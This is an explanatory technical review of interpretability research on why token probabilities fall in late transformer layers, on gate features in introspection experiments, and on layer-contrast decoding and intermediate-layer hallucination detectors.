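A word's probability can fall simply because the word is relevant but doesn't come next. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the Jacobian lens shows a different kind of content near the output. Asked to "Count to five and introspect deeply", Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five. In the layers before the last few, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which track progress through the count, and "thoughts", "AI" and "consciousness", which reflect the rest of the request. In the final few layers, which the paper calls the "motor" regime, the predicted next token replaced these words.

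This would explain why "spider" disappears before the model answers "8". Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer, which showed that the later layers had already used the word by then. Such a drop in probability isn't evidence against the word, and the model might write it a sentence later.

It is less clear that the same change explains why the probability of "yes" fell in concept injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues began the reply with "The answer is", which makes "yes" a natural next token, but its probability still fell. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, the model could begin its reply with other words, so a switch to predicting the next word could have lowered the probabilities of both "yes" and "no". It would not have favoured "no" over "yes" unless the reply was about to begin with "no".

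Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, studied more generally how layers differ in function. They deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, then compared the output with the original models' output on text from the Pile, a large public collection. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original prediction accuracy. Changes to the middle layers did little harm, but changing the first layer severely damaged the predictions. Swapping the last two layers did the same in Pythia, while GPT-2 largely kept its predictions.

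From this and other measurements, including some on Microsoft's Phi models, Lad and colleagues propose four overlapping stages:

1. Detokenization combines neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. Feature engineering builds up information about the text, with little progress towards a next token.
3. Prediction ensembling, from about halfway, turns that information into candidates for the next token, with many components each contributing a vote.
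4. Residual sharpening, in the last layers, removes features that would add noise to the prediction.

Sharpening, the last stage, explains why lower-ranked tokens lose probability in late layers, but it should help a token that is already ahead. If "yes" has 90% at layer 60, removing noise would shift probability to it from its rivals. A leading token's probability falls only if a competitor overtakes it or if the layers do the opposite of sharpening.

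Late layers sometimes lower a token's probability. In some Pythia models, the entropy of the logit-lens distribution, which measures how widely probability is spread, rose again in the final layers. Lad and colleagues suggest that these layers reduce overconfidence in the model's predictions. However, the stages of processing they describe are averages over a million tokens, and deleting a layer removes all its effects at once, so the experiment can't show which component lowered which word's probability, or why.

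Newer evidence from Oskin's main model hints that the last layer treats token predictions differently. A vector added before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the output, while one added in the last third of the layers kept up to eight tenths. The share kept was higher for later layers, except at the top layer. Oskin describes the top layer as consuming content that points along token directions instead of carrying it forward. A "yes" that the logit lens reads easily at the second-to-last layer is this kind of content, so the last layer may change it.

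### Correcting a tempting repetition

The best understood component that lowers a token's probability is L10H7, an attention head in the 12-layer model GPT-2 Small. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what this head does on ordinary web text. In "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" because the word has just appeared. L10H7 attends back to that "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

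The researchers examined the head's weights before testing this on text. For 85% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. For 96% of the vocabulary, when a token is the current prediction, the head attends to it more strongly than to any other token.

They then removed everything from the head's output except copy suppression. At each position they kept only what it read from the 5% of earlier tokens that the logit lens rated most likely to come next, and only the part of its output that lowered those tokens. If D_kept is the average KL divergence from the model's normal predictions after this intervention, and D_removed is the divergence after replacing the head's whole direct output by its average, then

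share explained = 1 − D_kept / D_removed

Copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the output. The head lowers a token's probability because the token is already in the text and earlier layers predict it. Earlier studies of narrow tasks had found heads in GPT-2 that consistently favoured the wrong answer, and McDougall and colleagues show that these heads were also suppressing copying. Across ordinary text, copy suppression improves the model's predictions.

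The head also gives some support to the logit lens. At layer 10 the prediction is only a direction in the residual stream, and the head responds to it, so in this case the network uses roughly what the lens reads out.

A yes-or-no question that spells out both options puts "yes" in the context, where a copy-suppression head could attend to it and lower its probability. An easy test is to rephrase the question without "yes", which should make the drop smaller if this explanation is right. Copy suppression also depends on which token the earlier layers predict, regardless of its meaning, so the head should lower "no" just as readily when "no" is the most probable answer in those layers.

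Removing a component can understate its effect, because later heads may react to the removal. McDougall and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and Mary gives milk to someone whose name is left blank. The model fills in "John", and three heads copy that name to the output. When the researchers disabled all three, later heads made up for part of the loss, and 39% of that compensation came from two suppressing heads that no longer had a prediction to suppress. Similarly, if removing an early source of "yes" hardly changes its final probability, the source may still have mattered, because removing it also stopped later components from suppressing "yes".

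### Suppression neurons

Single MLP neurons can also lower a token's probability. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, so multiplying that vector by the unembedding gives its direct effect on every token's logit. Prediction neurons sharply raise the logits of a small set of tokens and barely change the rest, while suppression neurons sharply lower the logits of a small set.

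Lad and colleagues counted prediction and suppression neurons using a method from Gurnee and others' earlier work on GPT-2. Prediction neurons appeared around the middle of the network, peaked at about 85% of its depth and then declined. Suppression neurons were densest in the final layers, where they outnumbered prediction neurons in all the models. The total size of the MLP outputs also peaked there. One would therefore expect many tokens to lose probability in the late layers on many prompts.

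A suppression neuron's activity can depend closely on context. Lad and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether the next token would be "ing" from the activations of 32 neurons. The best single-neuron classifiers used suppression neurons and did about as well as the model itself. Even a routine fall in a token's probability may therefore differ between prompts. The neuron counts, however, describe what the neurons' weights would do, so they don't show that suppression neurons caused the fall of "yes" on a particular prompt. Showing that would require holding those neurons at their usual activation and checking whether "yes" recovers.

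### Lowering confidence without changing the answer

Other neurons lower a leading token's probability without targeting it. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes "entropy neurons" in the last layer, which write large vectors with almost no direct effect on any logit. In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding nearly ignores about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, and entropy neurons write almost entirely into those dimensions. This makes the residual stream vector larger, so the final normalization divides it by a larger number, which shrinks all the differences between logits.

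To check that the normalization was responsible, the researchers replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss, a measure of prediction error. They then did the same with the normalization's divisor held at its original value. Holding the divisor fixed made the change in loss much smaller for six entropy neurons but made little difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. The researchers found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

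The effect on a single probability can be large. Suppose "yes" has a logit of 15 and each of 50,000 other tokens has a logit of 0, so "yes" has a probability of 98.5%. If the divisor doubles, the logit of "yes" drops to 7.5 and its probability to 3.5%. But "yes" is still about 1,800 times as probable as any other token, so greedy decoding would write it in both cases.

But shrinking the logits can't change which of two tokens is more probable. A logit difference of +6 divided by any positive number stays positive, so the leading token's share of the pair's combined probability can approach 50% but never drop below it. In a model whose final normalization only rescales, a move from +6 to −6 requires some component to change the vector's direction. Comparing the lens's logit difference before and after the fall is therefore a quick first check. A change in scale may be enough to explain the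 fall if "yes" still leads "no", but not if the sign has changed.

Direct logit attribution misses entropy neurons because it gives them contributions near zero. Their effect appears only through ρ, which the method treats as given. The probability of "yes" can therefore fall even when the contributions show no component opposing it.

Stolfo and colleagues describe another group, token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. When a model is uncertain, its predictions move closer to the overall token frequencies, and these neurons help control how much. Unlike rescaling the logits, this can change which of two tokens ranks higher. If "no" is ten times as common as "yes" in the training text, adding half the natural logarithm of each token's frequency to its logit would favour "no" by 0.5 × ln 10, or 1.15 logits. Producing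 the full 12 logits would require a multiplier of 5.2, which would also change the gap between any two tokens whose frequencies differ a thousandfold by 36 logits. Frequency could plausibly decide between "yes" and "no" when their logits are close, but it is a poor explanation for a large reversal.

These neurons lower confidence, so, as expected, they made predictions worse when the model was right and better when it was wrong. Entropy neurons, for example, reduced confidence when GPT-2 was continuing a repeated passage, where a confident mistake would greatly increase its loss. On this view, a late fall in a token's probability is a hedge that protects the model's average accuracy but sometimes makes it miss a correct answer.

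### Erasing information after use

Late layers may also lower a token by accident, while removing something else. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the components that write to it, and Elhage and colleagues suggested that some components free up space by cancelling what others have written. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a 4-layer model. They measured how much of one vector b is still present in another vector a with the ratio

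PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

which is 1 if b is fully present and 0 if none of it is left. The output of one head in the first layer stayed near 1 through the second layer. At the attention step of the third, the ratio fell to 0.12. Six of the eight heads there wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the earlier output.

Those six later heads were evidently reading the first head's output and writing its negative, rather than writing a fixed vector that happened to point the other way. When the researchers subtracted the first head's output from what the six heads read, but left it in the residual stream, the ratio stayed at 0.91 after the attention step.

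Attribution is misleading when later attention heads erase what an earlier head wrote. It assigns the earlier head a contribution to some token and the later heads an opposing one, although the two mostly cancel and may have nothing to do with that token. On random text, the later heads cancelled about 61% of the earlier head's apparent contribution on average.

Janiak and colleagues then built prompts that exploit the problem. For "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model correctly predicts "bottom", and according to attribution, the first-layer head helps "bottom" beat "top". They replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times, and its apparent contribution hardly changed, so the head could not have been using the prompt's content to choose the word. For four other heads with high attributed contributions on each prompt, the same replacement changed the apparent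 contribution severely.

If something similar happens near the output of a large model, a "yes" in the middle layers could be a side effect of information stored along a direction that overlaps with the one for "yes". The late layers would then lower the probability of "yes" by erasing that information, and the drop would be unrelated to the question. In that case, removing the earlier vector from the late components' input should stop them from writing output that cancels it, and the same "yes" should appear and disappear across many unrelated prompts.

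This example comes from a single head in a very small model, and the researchers don't claim that it generalizes. The studies of copy suppression and confidence neurons date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now several generations old. They show that transformers learn such mechanisms, but how much each one contributes to a late-layer drop in a token's probability in a current chat model has to be measured in that model.

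### A learned default of "no"

The most detailed recent work on a newer model tests whether it detects an injected thought. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) injected 500 concepts into Gemma3-27B, a Google chat model with 62 layers. They added each concept's vector at layer 37 and kept it active while the model replied. The replies mentioned an injection in about 39% of the trials that had one, and in none of the trials that didn't.

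The researchers first replaced the output of each later MLP with its average from runs without injection. Replacing the layer 45 MLP's output had the largest effect, cutting detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. This MLP was also the only component that clearly raised detection when they copied its activity from an injected run into a normal one. Whole attention layers made little difference.

To see inside the MLPs, the researchers used transcoders, separately trained networks that imitate an MLP with a large number of features, few of which are active at once. They calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the logit of "Yes" relative to "No", and called the 200 that lowered it most "gates". In ordinary text, the top gate, at layer 45, responds to the words just before an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no". It is most active when nothing has been injected, and its activation drops when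 the researchers add or subtract a concept vector.

Most of the push on the answer therefore comes from the absence of a "No" signal. The interventions bear this out:

| Change to the features | Detection before | Detection after |
|---|---|---|
| Injected runs, gates reset to their values without injection | 39.5% | 10.1% |
| Normal runs, gates set to their values from injected runs | 0% | up to 25.1% |
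| Injected runs, about 441,000 evidence carriers reset | 38.6% | 13.8% |
| Normal runs, evidence carriers set to their values from injected runs | 0% | about 10.5% |

The evidence carriers are features that become more active as the injection gets stronger and whose output suppresses the gates. Most lie just after the injected layer. Some respond to particular concepts, such as geological terms for "granite", and others to interjections or changes of tone. No small group of them is essential. When the researchers reset all the carriers for the top gate in injected runs, the gate became about twice as active, which confirms that the carriers suppress it. An injection therefore activates many weak carriers, which suppress the gates, and the model no longer defaults to "No".

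The 200 features that most favoured "Yes" pushed towards detection according to attribution, but resetting them barely changed the detection rate, and switching them on in normal runs produced almost no detections. Like the head in the cupboard example, they contributed a lot to a logit without causing the answer.

When the researchers forced the reply to begin with a claim of detection and asked only for the concept, resetting the gates had much less effect, lowering correct answers from 57.7% to 46.2%. So information about the concept reaches the output largely by routes other than the gates. A model whose gates stay active can output "No" and still carry enough information to name the concept when its reply is forced to start with a claim of detection.

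### Where the default comes from

The base version of Gemma3-27B, before post-training, lacks this arrangement. Its outputs reported an injection in 42.3% of runs without one, about as often as in runs with one. The top gate responded much more weakly to injection, and no single layer stood out. The gate comparison is slightly biased against the base model because the researchers analyzed it with a transcoder trained on the chat version. The layer experiments don't need a transcoder, and they also suggest that the base model lacks this arrangement.

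Macar and colleagues looked for the training stage at which the ability appears, using OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model with public versions from each stage. They found that it appeared during direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows a model pairs of replies and trains it to make the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. The table starts from the version before DPO, which had learned only to imitate example replies. A negative figure means the model claimed injections more often when there were none.

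| Further training | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| The developers' own DPO | +9.8 |
| DPO on 5,000 random pairs from the same data | +14.4 |
| The same, with preferred and rejected replies shuffled | +0.6 |
| The same, with preferred and rejected replies swapped | −21.8 |
| Imitating only the preferred replies | −13.5 |

The effect depended on the contrast between better and worse replies, since imitating the better ones alone did nothing useful. The topics hardly mattered, as the score stayed positive when any one subject, such as safety, code or mathematics, was left out. Training on general preferences seems to teach the model a default "No" that an injection can disturb, though Macar and colleagues did not identify how. DPO alone also falls well short of the full effect in Gemma, giving the base model a score of at most +4.6,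 compared with +38.2 for Google's chat version.

Part of the default may be specific to denying mental states. The researchers trained five chat models further to prefer replies that affirmed some functional counterpart of inner states over replies that denied having any. At a moderate injection strength, all five then got better at distinguishing injections from normal runs. Training on emotional language mainly produced false alarms, and training on tentative language had no effect. Weakening refusal behaviour in general also raised detection, modestly increased false alarms, and left the gates in place.

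"Denial" is a one-sided name for what the gates do, because switching them off in normal runs made the model report injections that hadn't happened. Macar and colleagues improved the trade-off between missed injections and false alarms by training a single constant vector, added at layer 29, on correct answers for 400 concepts. The vector raised detection of 100 other concepts by 75 percentage points, with no false alarms. The information needed for a better answer was therefore present on most of the trials that the unmodified model got wrong, and the model was stricter about reporting injections than it had to be.

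### Gates and the final fall in Qwen

Macar and colleagues mention the collapse of "yes" at the end of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as another case of ability that ordinary prompts fail to bring out. The gates may not explain this collapse, because the depths don't match well. The most important gate is at layer 45 of 62, or 73% of the way through Gemma, which corresponds to about layer 46 of Qwen's 64. In Qwen, the logit lens shows "yes" starting to rise at about layer 48 and collapsing only in the last two or three layers. A gate at 73% depth would influence how the answer forms, well before the collapse begins.

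Some of the 200 gates are in later layers, up to layer 61 of Gemma, and similar features in Qwen could act at the right depth, but nobody appears to have shown that they do. The timing of the injections could also matter, since Gemma's continued during the reply and Qwen's ended before the question.

One could test the idea by finding the components in Qwen's last three layers that lower "yes" relative to "no" and setting them to the values they have on unrelated questions. Running the test once with the normalization's divisor fixed and once with it free to vary would separate a change of scale from a push towards "no". The test needs runs both with and without an injection. If "yes" recovered equally in both, the last layers would be applying a default answer regardless of what the earlier layers had detected. If it recovered mainly after an injection, they would be removing information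 that could have made the written answer more accurate.

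## Whether intermediate readouts help to judge an answer

An intermediate readout would be useful if it led to a better answer than the one the model writes or helped identify answers that are likely to be wrong. Researchers have tried both, mostly with factual questions. Most of this work uses open models because the methods need access to activations.

### Decoding by contrasting layers

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method for changing the answer. In its example about the capital of Washington state, "Seattle" has a high probability throughout the network, presumably because it fits the sentence, while the probability of "Olympia", the correct answer, rises in the higher layers. DoLa therefore scores a token by how much its probability has grown since an earlier layer.

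For each new token, the method applies the logit lens to a set of candidate layers. It picks the layer M whose distribution differs most from the final one, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of the KL divergence). If q_N is the final distribution and q_M the one at layer M, a token's score is

F(x) = log( q_N(x) / q_M(x) )

A softmax over these scores gives new probabilities proportional to q_N(x)/q_M(x). A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million would have a ratio of 1,000 despite still being very unlikely, so DoLa excludes every token whose final-layer probability is less than a tenth of the top token's.

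Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on four sizes of LLaMA, Meta's 2023 model. On the open-ended version of TruthfulQA, DoLa raised a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness by 12 to 17 points. Some of this gain came from fewer refusals, since "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative. With DoLa, the 33-billion-parameter model gave that reply 8.2% of the time instead of 38.1%, and its share of truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. Accuracy on StrategyQA, which requires several steps of reasoning, rose by 1 to 4 points. DoLa increased the time per token by only 1% to 8%.

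The gains mostly disappeared on other models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested ten models from seven families in *Steering off Course*. They also found an error in the original multiple-choice scoring, which added up F over an answer's tokens without applying the softmax, so an answer's length could affect its score. The table gives corrected results on TruthfulQA for eight of the models. "Accuracy" is the share of questions on which the model prefers the correct option, and "probability on true options" comes from a version of the test with several true options.

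| Model | Accuracy, ordinary decoding | Accuracy, DoLa | Probability on true options, ordinary decoding | Probability on true options, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 26% | 32% | 41% | 52% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23% | 26% | 37% | 52% |
| Llama 2 7B | 29% | 29% | 43% | 44% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% | 32% | 49% | 49% |
| Mistral 7B | 32% | 32% | 48% | 48% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | 35% | 56% | 56% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39% | 37% | 58% | 51% |
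| Qwen 2 72B | 44% | 39% | 63% | 46% |

The last column shows 52% for LLaMA 7B, but the original paper reported 64%. Da Silva and colleagues used the DoLa settings that gave each model its highest accuracy. This should favour the method, yet only LLaMA and Pythia improved clearly.

Their logit-lens plots suggest this is because the probabilities of correct and incorrect answer tokens both start low and begin to rise at the same layer, so a contrast with an earlier layer does little to separate them. *PruneCD* (2025) found that DoLa often selects the earliest layer available, and that the resulting weak contrast failed to correct wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It proposes skipping eight intermediate layers and contrasting the output of the remaining layers with that of the full model. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) instead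 uses attention to choose the contrast layer.

DoLa has also done little against confident errors. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied cases where post-trained models gave a wrong answer to a factual question a probability of at least 95%. They tested DoLa and four other methods that don't change the model's weights, such as asking the model to correct itself. With settings that preserved at least 97% of correct answers, these methods removed at most 5% to 8% of the confident errors.

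### Late gains and late losses

DoLa favours answers that gain probability in the late layers, whereas stopping early (answering from an intermediate readout) favours answers that those layers have not yet made less likely. The two methods can therefore give opposite answers when the final distribution is the same, as in this invented example. "Olympia" is correct in both rows, and the DoLa column counts only the two cities.

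| Course of the probabilities | Earlier layer: Olympia, Seattle | Final layer: Olympia, Seattle | "Olympia" under DoLa | Answer from stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer rises late | 5%, 50% | 30%, 45% | 87% | Seattle |
| The correct answer falls late | 50%, 5% | 30%, 45% | 6% | Olympia |

In the first row, the ratios are 30/5 = 6 for "Olympia" and 45/50 = 0.9 for "Seattle", so DoLa gives "Olympia" a probability of 6/6.9, or 87%. In the second row, the ratios are 0.6 for "Olympia" and 9 for "Seattle", so DoLa makes the wrong answer more likely than ordinary decoding does. If a model loses correct answers in its late layers, DoLa would make that problem worse.

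DoLa suits a model whose early layers favour a familiar default answer and whose late layers retrieve the fact but don't raise its probability enough. Stopping early suits prompts on which late layers add something misleading, such as labels copied from false examples. But it would have produced "flower" when Llama-2 was translating into Chinese, and 21 or 42 instead of 49 in the arithmetic problem, because the model needed its late layers to reach the right answer. Neither method helps if the model never retrieved the fact.

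The curves alone don't show which method to use. In both rows, one city rises and the other falls, so a person who doesn't know the capital can't tell whether the rising city is right. Some newer methods make the same choice in advance. *DeLTa* (2025) predicts logits from their trajectory across layers, which gives weight to late trends. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping* (2026) uses cosine similarity to compare the change in the distribution at one layer with the change at the next. If the similarity is sufficiently negative, the later layer has reversed the previous change, and the method treats it as a source of hallucination. DoLa could treat the same reversal as the arrival of factual knowledge. Results on similar questions with known answers would be a better basis for choosing a method.

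### Predicting which answers are wrong

A detector doesn't have to know the right answer. It only has to rank wrong answers as more suspect than correct ones, which the AUC measures (0.5 is chance). *ICR Probe* (2025), which appeared at the computational-linguistics conference ACL, bases its detector on how each layer updates the residual stream. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *TriLens*, a preprint, use the logit lens more directly. At every layer they read out the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, and record the entropy of each readout:

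H = −Σ_v p(v) · log p(v)

Entropy is higher when the probability is spread more widely. It doesn't depend on which tokens hold the probability, so the detector doesn't need to track a particular answer. A small classifier takes 84 to 126 of these numbers as input, depending on the model. Yang and colleagues tested it on Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B with four sets of questions. The table gives the lowest and highest AUC across the 12 combinations of model and question set.

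| Detector | AUC |
|---|---|
| Perplexity, from the final probabilities | 0.53–0.75 |
| SAPLMA, a probe on hidden states | 0.70–0.83 |
| ICR Probe | 0.74–0.84 |
| TriLens | 0.81–0.94 |

TriLens did best in 11 of the 12 combinations. In another comparison, a detector built on DoLa's divergence between layers scored 0.76 to 0.89, and adding that divergence to the entropies barely changed the results. When trained on one set of questions and tested on another, TriLens averaged 0.848 and the hidden-state probe averaged 0.678.

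But in these tests, the models read answers that the researchers supplied. High entropy may show that a text is surprising to the model, but recognising an error to which the model itself assigned a high probability is a different problem. The wording of supplied answers can also reveal which ones are wrong. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) built a baseline that compares only the text of the wrong answer and the reference answer. It scored 0.98 on HaluEval, one of the four sets used for TriLens. Their own detector, a probe on differences between layers, fell from 0.96 to 0.62 on HaluEval when the model wrote its own answers. They didn't test TriLens, so we don't know how well it would score on answers the model wrote itself.

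Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared 22 detectors on Llama-3.3-70B. On HaluBench, whose questions they classify as freely answered, the average log-probability of the reply scored 0.56 and DoLa's contrast scored 0.62, while two supervised probes reached 0.91. Their text-only baseline scored 0.77, so wording may account for part of the probes' success. On RAGTruth, where replies must agree with retrieved documents, most detectors were near chance. They state that all the detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their results include a 0.78 and a 0.39.

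A detector can also follow particular words across the layers, as in studies of a layer gap. In *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories*, a conference paper published without peer review, Lee and Yoshinaga (2026) asked six models whether statements were true. They tracked the logits of "True", "Yes", "Correct" and their opposites, then trained a classifier to predict whether the statement was true. They tested it on subjects absent from its training. For Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier was right 90.7% of the time, compared with 90.5% for a hidden-state probe and 90.0% for the model's own answers.

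The gain was much larger for Llama-3.2-1B, from 50.8% to 73.9%, but the probe did slightly better at 75.0%. An accuracy of 50.8% on a balanced test could mean that the model nearly always gave the same answer. Villuri and colleagues corrected that problem in another small model by moving the threshold on its final logits. Without a comparison to this simpler correction, it is unclear whether the earlier layers added anything.

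Lee and Yoshinaga also found that the probabilities of affirmative words tended to rise at earlier layers than those of negative words, whether or not the statement was true. A change from "True" to "False" between layers may therefore be normal for a correct answer. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* found that the average probability curves for right and wrong multiple-choice answers jumped at similar layers. The curves for wrong answers levelled off at lower probabilities, but this difference was also visible at the final layer.

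A detector would be most useful for confident errors, because the final probability doesn't distinguish them from confident correct answers. In the five pairs of models that Huang and colleagues compared, post-training multiplied the number of confident errors by 10 to 35. Under the logit lens, confident right and wrong answers developed in nearly the same way through the middle layers and settled only in about the last 15% of the layers. Some of the similarity near the output is due to selection, since both groups included only answers with a final probability of at least 95%. But the researchers found no earlier sign of the errors, and the correct token tended to rank very low when the model made them.

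A detector may also use information that users don't have. *LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026), a master's project, reports an AUC of 0.815 for predicting errors from how a token's rank changes across layers, compared with 0.778 for the final probability. The method tracks the rank of the correct next token, so it can only score a prediction when the answer is already known.

### Checking a single gap

Even a detector with a good AUC can't explain a particular gap. In an invented example, a 40-layer model receives the prompt "The capital of Turkey is" and writes "Istanbul". The logit lens gives "Ankara" 60% and "Istanbul" 20% at layer 26, but their output probabilities are 15% and 80%.

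The first thing to settle is what to count. Lederman and Mahowald added up the probabilities of "yes" with and without a capital letter or leading space, and for Qwen included Chinese equivalents. A city's name may also take several tokens. *TRACE* (2026) scores a whole candidate at layer l by running the model on the prompt followed by that candidate and averaging over its m tokens:

s_l = (1/m) · Σ_t log p_l(v_t)

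where p_l(v_t) is the lens probability of the candidate's token number t, given the tokens before it. Averaging stops longer names from scoring lower simply because they have more tokens. The first token still deserves a separate look, because the rest of "Istanbul" is easy to predict once the name has begun.

One can then check the gap in six steps:

1. Compare it with a matched baseline at the same layer. Run the sentence with 50 other countries and read "Ankara" at layer 26 each time, because the lens may overrate the word on any prompt. It also helps to look at the top token. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026), the top token in the middle layers was often an ordinary word instead of one of the answer letters.
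2. Try a second lens. If a tuned or Jacobian lens also puts "Ankara" ahead, drift and the final normalization become less likely explanations for the lead. If only the tuned lens fails to show it, that lens may have absorbed a real suppression.
3. Ask control questions with the same target token. "The largest city in Turkey is" keeps the country and changes the correct answer to Istanbul. If "Ankara" leads at layer 26 here too, the reading may reflect only an association with Turkey.
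4. Vary the wording and read the full replies. A gap in one sentence could be an accident of that sentence. The reply may also begin "Istanbul was the capital until 1923" and then name Ankara, in which case the model hasn't given a wrong answer at all.
5. Intervene and see whether the text changes. The lens alone can't show whether the model uses what it reads out. Find the late components that lower "Ankara" relative to "Istanbul", set them to their average values on unrelated prompts, and generate the reply again. Repeat this with randomly chosen components and on questions the model already answers correctly.
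6. Check against an independent truth. An atlas shows that Ankara is the capital, but one success can't show how often the middle layers are right. That takes many questions with known answers, including those the model answered correctly.

The table shows what each check could find in this case.

| Check | Result that would make the gap matter | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
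| Baseline | "Ankara" averages 0.1% at layer 26 for other countries | "Ankara" averages 55% there |
| Second lens | Tuned and Jacobian lenses also put "Ankara" ahead | Neither does, which weakens the case without settling it |
| Control question | "Istanbul" leads at layer 26 for the largest city | "Ankara" leads there too |
| Wording | "Ankara" leads at layer 26 in nine of ten wordings, and the replies still name Istanbul | The lead appears in one wording only |
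| Intervention | The reply changes to "Ankara", while other correct answers stay the same | The reply doesn't change, or random components have the same effect |
| Independent truth | On other questions with a gap, the middle-layer answer is right more often than the written one | The written answer is right more often |

Some of these results are stronger evidence than others. If "Ankara" averages 55% in prompts about other countries, the original 60% is no longer evidence of a retrieved fact. A failed intervention is less decisive, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong components, or other components may have compensated. If the intervention also changes the reply to "Ankara" when the question asks for the largest city, it has only made that word more likely. If nine other wordings of the question produce "Ankara" in the text, the model has the fact and the user can get it without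 a lens.

The last check can show that a gap is a useful warning even when the middle-layer answer is a poor replacement. Suppose the model names 170 of 200 capitals correctly, and on 40 of the questions a different city has the highest probability at layer 26. Of those 40 questions, the middle-layer city is correct on 12, the written city on 22, and neither on 6. Replacing the written answer at every gap would correct 12 errors and introduce 22. But 18 of the 40 written answers with a gap are wrong (45%), compared with 12 of the other 160 (7.5%), so a gap is a good reason to look the answer up. The lens adds nothing if those 18 answers also have low final probabilities, which are easier to read.
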